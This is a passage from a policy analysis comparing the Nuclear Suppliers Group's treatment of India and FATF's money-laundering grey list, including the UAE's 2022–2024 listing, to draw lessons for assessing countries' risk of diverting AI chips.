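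Naming these buyers could help smugglers, but publishing totals would not. The group says its members have refused few NPT countries, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Outsiders can't check this, because the group doesn't collect or publish figures on licences. The European Union does publish totals for all dual-use goods. Its members refused 813 licences in 2022, for goods worth 0.04% of the EU's exports to the rest of the world.

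### What exclusion achieved

Exclusion probably slowed India's nuclear programme and made it more expensive, but nobody can say by how much. India waited 24 years between its first and second rounds of tests, and political decisions may explain more of that gap than a lack of equipment does. India still built nuclear weapons, and Pakistan built its own partly with enrichment technology stolen from Europe.

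Exclusion also pushed India to develop its own industry. *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that an Indian delegate told the UN in October 2026 that a fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, designed to produce more fuel than it uses, had started a sustained nuclear reaction. India had begun building the reactor in 2004 and hoped to finish it in 2010. India might have wanted such a reactor even without being excluded, because it has little uranium and plenty of thorium, which breeder reactors could help it use.

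It is also uncertain how much electricity India lost because of the restrictions. After the 2008 exemption, India planned 12 nuclear power plants with American and French companies, but none had materialised by 2024. Officials involved told Hibbs that the biggest obstacle was India's law on who pays after an accident. The Arms Control Association believes that lifting the restrictions also harmed security, because imported fuel let India save its own uranium for bombs, and Pakistan responded by speeding up its weapons production.

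The clearest benefit was better export controls. India passed a law against spreading weapons of mass destruction in 2005, committed to the group's guidelines in 2008, and updated its control lists to match the group's in April 2016, a month before it applied for membership. The 2005 law may owe as much to a 2004 UN resolution requiring every country to have such controls. But the timing in 2008 and 2016 strongly suggests that India was trying to qualify, which it could do because the lists were public. Pakistan also updated its lists in 2016.

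As with the supercomputers, India knew why other countries restricted its access, so its case doesn't support keeping criteria secret. India kept its weapons but changed its export laws, which was a much smaller concession than giving up the weapons.

India was still outside the group in 2026, although it could buy much of what it needed. In July Australia agreed to sell it uranium, 12 years after the two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement (Dutta, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, 2026). In August India was preparing to open its nuclear industry to private and foreign investors (The Express Tribune, *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology*, 2026). The consensus rule that keeps India out of the group now also protects its access to supplies, because all the members would have to agree to cancel the 2008 exemption.

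India still wants membership. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) lists strategic legitimacy and access to advanced technology among India's goals in seeking it. During a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi in 2026, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's bid, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*. Jordan and Namibia, which both belong to the NPT, have also applied, but the group still had the same 48 members in May 2026.

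## The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publicly lists whole countries, as the United States does for access to chips, but it also publishes the grades behind a listing and the reforms that would end the listing. The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and regional partner bodies extend its system to most of the world.

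Countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them go on a list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", better known as the grey list. A harsher black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 places in June. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October. That left 18 on the grey list.

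### From grades to a review

FATF or a partner body first carries out a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work. They grade the country's technical compliance with each of FATF's 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to keep records, as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also grade its effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers, as high, substantial, moderate or low. FATF expects the country to prove that its system works, so missing statistics count against it. The final report is public, apart from confidential information.

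Under the October 2024 version of FATF's procedures, a country qualifies for a special review if it meets any one of four tests:

- It gets one of the two lowest grades on at least 15 of the 40 recommendations.
- It gets one of those grades on at least three of six essential recommendations. These cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism-related asset freezes, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
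- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two.
- Its effectiveness is low on at least six outcomes.

Suppose a country called Lorvia has 14 poor technical grades, including two on essential recommendations, and its effectiveness is rated moderate on eight outcomes and low on one. It meets none of the tests for review. If the experts lower one of the moderate grades to low, Lorvia qualifies. The threshold is exact, but the grades depend on judgement, so Lorvia's delegation has good reason to argue over a single grade.

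Members can also nominate a country outside the evaluation cycle if they have "direct and specific knowledge" of a serious problem. They must explain the problem in writing and provide supporting material, such as concrete cases.

FATF doesn't actively review every country that qualifies. FATF (2024) announced that it would concentrate on its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sectors exceed $10 billion. The earlier plan set this threshold at $5 billion. FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next round.

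The announcement and the procedures set different rules for the poorest countries. According to the announcement, FATF would not prioritise one of the UN's least developed countries unless members agreed that it posed a significant risk. Under the procedures, such a country with a financial sector above the limit is excused only if members agree that it does not pose a significant risk. FATF works by consensus, so if members disagree about the risk, the country would not be prioritised under the announcement's rule but would not be excused under the procedures. FATF last amended the procedures in June 2026.

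### A year's warning and a published way out

A country that qualifies for active review normally gets a 12-month observation period to work on the key recommended actions from its evaluation. Least developed countries generally get two years. A country that has fully or largely completed those actions by the end of its observation period leaves the process without being put on the grey list.

Otherwise, FATF and the country draw up an action plan with a deadline for each item, and FATF asks a senior politician to commit to it. Once members adopt the plan, FATF puts the country on the grey list and publishes a short statement of what remains to be done. A group of officials from other governments then checks the country's progress, grading each item as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. If the country misses most of its deadlines, FATF may publicly call for banks everywhere to apply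 stricter checks to its business, and later for countermeasures. *International cooperation* (2026), a page by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reports that in October 2026 FATF gave Vietnam until the next meeting to make "tangible improvements".

When a country finishes its plan, at least five people from the monitoring group visit it, normally for two days. They meet ministers, officials and private companies to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last. FATF then decides at its next meeting whether to remove the country from the list.

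The voting rules make it easier to leave the grey list than the Entity List, where any one agency can block removal. If the monitoring group agrees that a country should leave the grey list, the country leaves unless the full membership reaches a consensus against removal. But if the group can't agree, the country stays on the list until the full membership reaches a consensus to remove it. A rival government with a seat in the group can therefore still cause a long delay.

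### The United Arab Emirates, 2020 to 2024

FATF adopted its evaluation of the UAE in February 2020. The assessors found few prosecutions for money laundering given the country's risks, especially in Dubai. After an observation period that the pandemic lengthened, FATF put the UAE on the grey list on 4 March 2022. In FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2022), the UAE's action plan had seven tasks:

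- ask other countries for legal help more often in investigations of money laundering, terrorist financing and related crimes
- identify the risks in non-financial businesses, such as estate agents and gold dealers
- get banks and these businesses to file more and better reports of suspicious transactions
- work out how criminals could misuse companies
- give the financial intelligence unit more resources, and use its findings against the most serious kinds of laundering
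- investigate and prosecute more money-laundering cases of the kinds the country's risks would suggest
- find and combat evasion of sanctions

The UAE knew which areas to improve, but not exactly how much improvement FATF required. For example, FATF asked for a "sustained increase" in prosecutions without giving a number. FATF uses a numerical test to decide whether a country enters the process, but relies largely on judgement to decide when it can leave.

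Investment International credits the UAE with setting up an executive office against money laundering, creating a special court for financial crime and issuing new guidelines for businesses. It describes these as reforms since the listing, but the UAE set up the office in February 2021 and Dubai set up the court that August, both before the listing. So much of this work took place during the observation period, when the UAE already had a list of recommended actions and could still hope to avoid being listed. Malaysia reacted in much the same way when it faced possible American chip restrictions.

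In October 2023, FATF approved a visit to the UAE after finding that the country had substantially completed its plan, according to The National's *UAE removed from Financial Action Task Force grey list after reform progress* (2024). FATF removed the UAE from the list on 23 February 2024, after just under two years. Vixio's *FATF Takes UAE Off Greylist* (2024) calls this a short time, since Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022. The process took four years from the evaluation.

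Many people doubted that the UAE had changed enough. Reuters' *UAE dropped from FATF's financial crime watch list in win for nation* (2024) noted that the European Union still classed it as high-risk. The European Commission then proposed to remove the UAE from the EU's list, but in April the European Parliament rejected the proposal, partly over evidence that the UAE was helping Russia get round sanctions, and the EU did not remove it until 2025. In May 2024 an international group of journalists published *Dubai Unlocked*, which found alleged criminals and people under sanctions among the owners of Dubai property. Its records came mainly from 2020 and 2022, so they are better evidence of the original problem than of a failure to fix it.

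The UAE's record of cooperating with other countries was also mixed. In early 2023 a Dubai court refused to extradite two of the Gupta brothers, whom South Africa accuses of corruption on a huge scale. That December the UAE extradited Sanjay Shah, whom a Danish court later convicted of a $1.3 billion tax fraud.

FATF had asked the UAE to show more effort and better results, which is a lower standard than stopping most of the dirty money. Critics could at least check the UAE's removal from the grey list against seven published tasks, whereas the detailed security terms of its May 2025 chip agreement were secret.

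### What happens to laws and money after a listing

The list's effects are hard to measure because weak states are the most likely to be on it. Investors may leave a country because it is badly run rather than because FATF named it, and a country with poor laws has more room to improve them.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing made countries more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to FATF's standard. She argues that banks and investors use the list to identify risky countries and may then restrict their access to capital, which leads governments to change their laws. At the time, FATF usually chose a country for review if it had failed at least ten of the 16 most important recommendations. This helps with the problem of weak states, because a researcher can compare listed countries with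 unlisted ones that had similarly poor grades. But a law against terrorist financing is one of the easiest reforms to make on paper, so the result is weak evidence about enforcement.

In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, including a fall of 3% of GDP in foreign direct investment. To separate the effect of the list from the effect of being a weak state, they used a machine-learning method that selects which of many country characteristics to control for. The method can't control for anything unmeasured. If an unmeasured political crisis both frightened investors and stopped a government from meeting FATF's demands, the estimated effect of listing would include some of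 the damage caused by the crisis.

A newer study, Verastegui Lira's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2026), found a smaller immediate drop in inflows, of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. It combined a similar method with a comparison of flows just before and just after listing. A country's institutions rarely collapse within a few weeks, so a sudden drop is more likely to come from the announcement. This approach may understate the full effect, because a bad evaluation is public long before the listing and some investors will already have left.

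It is less certain that lost capital makes governments act. Case-Ruchala and Nance's 2021 conference draft, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, casts doubt on Morse's market explanation. Governments may respond because they are embarrassed, fear the black list or face direct pressure from larger countries. Their motive matters less for chips, because the United States can withhold them without waiting for investors to react.

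Publishing the criteria has not prevented over-compliance. FATF doesn't require stricter checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers, but money still leaves those countries. This may be partly because the EU, which generally copies FATF's list, does require stricter checks. Verastegui Lira found that only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after countries were removed from the list, much as French exporters were slow to return to Iran after sanctions ended.

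### Paper laws, large states and politics

A government can pass every law on FATF's list without enforcing any of them. In an experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for other people, in over 180 countries. They asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, though international standards required it. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy outside pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

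That result also supports the complaint that powerful states escape. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest effectiveness grade for preventing the misuse of companies, but the country had too few other bad grades to qualify for review. The tests count a country's weaknesses without weighing how much dirty money passes through each one, so a huge financial centre with one large gap can pass while a small country with many minor gaps fails. Tom Keatinge, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, called for higher standards for international financial centres when FATF changed its priorities in 2024 (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). The complaint is easy to overstate, however, because FATF has also listed two G20 members, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

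The grey list has burdened poor countries more than rich ones. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) reported that more than half of the countries on the list were in sub-Saharan Africa, although FATF had recently added Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco.

Pakistan's case suggests that published criteria don't prevent political influence. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its 2018 plan, but FATF kept it on the list and gave it a second plan with seven more. The next month India's foreign minister told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list "due to us". Pakistan had earlier asked FATF to remove India as co-chair of the group monitoring it. India's influence doesn't mean the findings were wrong. In 2022 a Pakistani court convicted Sajid Mir, a suspected planner of the 2008 Mumbai attacks, who Pakistani officials had said was dead.

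Politics can also keep a country off the list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

### Grading results instead of laws

FATF's main response to laws that existed only on paper was to start grading effectiveness in 2013. Malta's experience suggests that the change matters. BusinessNow.mt's *FATF sets new standards for more timely effective assessments* reports that Malta had no failing technical grades left by 2021, but FATF members voted to grey-list it anyway. FATF was concerned about how Malta dealt with tax crime and the hidden owners of companies. The methodology FATF (2022) adopted goes further, with recommendations that call for specific actions by specific dates.

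Results are harder to fake than laws, but a government can still inflate them. Banks can file thousands of useless reports about suspicious transactions, and prosecutors can charge couriers while ignoring the people who hired them. FATF tries to prevent this by asking about the quality of reports and the types of cases. These questions make gaming harder but give assessors more discretion, so countries find it harder to predict their grades.

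### What would work for chip diversion

Diversion is in some ways easier to assess than money laundering, because chip makers and server companies know what they have sold, while nobody has a complete list of the world's dirty money. If inspectors used those sales records to choose 150 servers in Lorvia at random, and 2% of all the servers there had gone missing, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding at least one missing server. They would need to open the machines to catch missing processors, as in the Megaspeed case in Indonesia.

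| Evidence | What it could show about Lorvia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Whether imports and re-exports match what sellers shipped | Smugglers mislabel goods |
| End-use checks | Whether chips are still where the buyer said they would be | A chip can disappear after the visit |
| Prosecutions | Whether Lorvia punishes smugglers | A low number may mean little smuggling or little effort |
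| Intelligence | Who organised a shipment and where it went | Disclosure could expose a source |

Lorvia could work with an action plan based on the first three. The grey list's observation period, graded progress and final visit would also suit rules on chip access, and governments already know how they work. FATF adopted a new evaluation of Malaysia (FATF, 2025) and one of Singapore (FATF, 2026). Nine months after Singapore's evaluation, BIS named both countries as diversion risks without giving them comparable grades or a clear exit path.

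Secret intelligence is harder to fit into such a system. FATF can leave confidential details out of a report and still grade a country mostly on evidence the country supplies. If Washington's main evidence against Lorvia were an intercepted message, Lorvia could have excellent records and still fail for reasons it couldn't examine. FATF's nomination rule offers a partial model, because a member that nominates a country must provide supporting material. Washington could use a secret tip to decide where to send inspectors, then base its grade on what they find. That wouldn't work if the chips had already left and the intercepted message was the only proof of where they went.

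FATF is also slow. It evaluates countries on a six-year cycle and usually gives them a year before listing them, while a smuggler could move a shipment within days. The US government might have to restrict sales first and assess the country afterwards. That would remove the incentive to avoid a listing, which seems to have worked on the UAE.

A chip regime would also lack FATF's peer review. FATF members grade one another, and the United States has to answer for its own shell companies. If Washington alone graded Lorvia's customs service, the Lorvian government might suspect that a trade dispute had influenced the grade, even if the method was public. FATF's method also would not help officials grade how closely a country's interests align with those of the United States.
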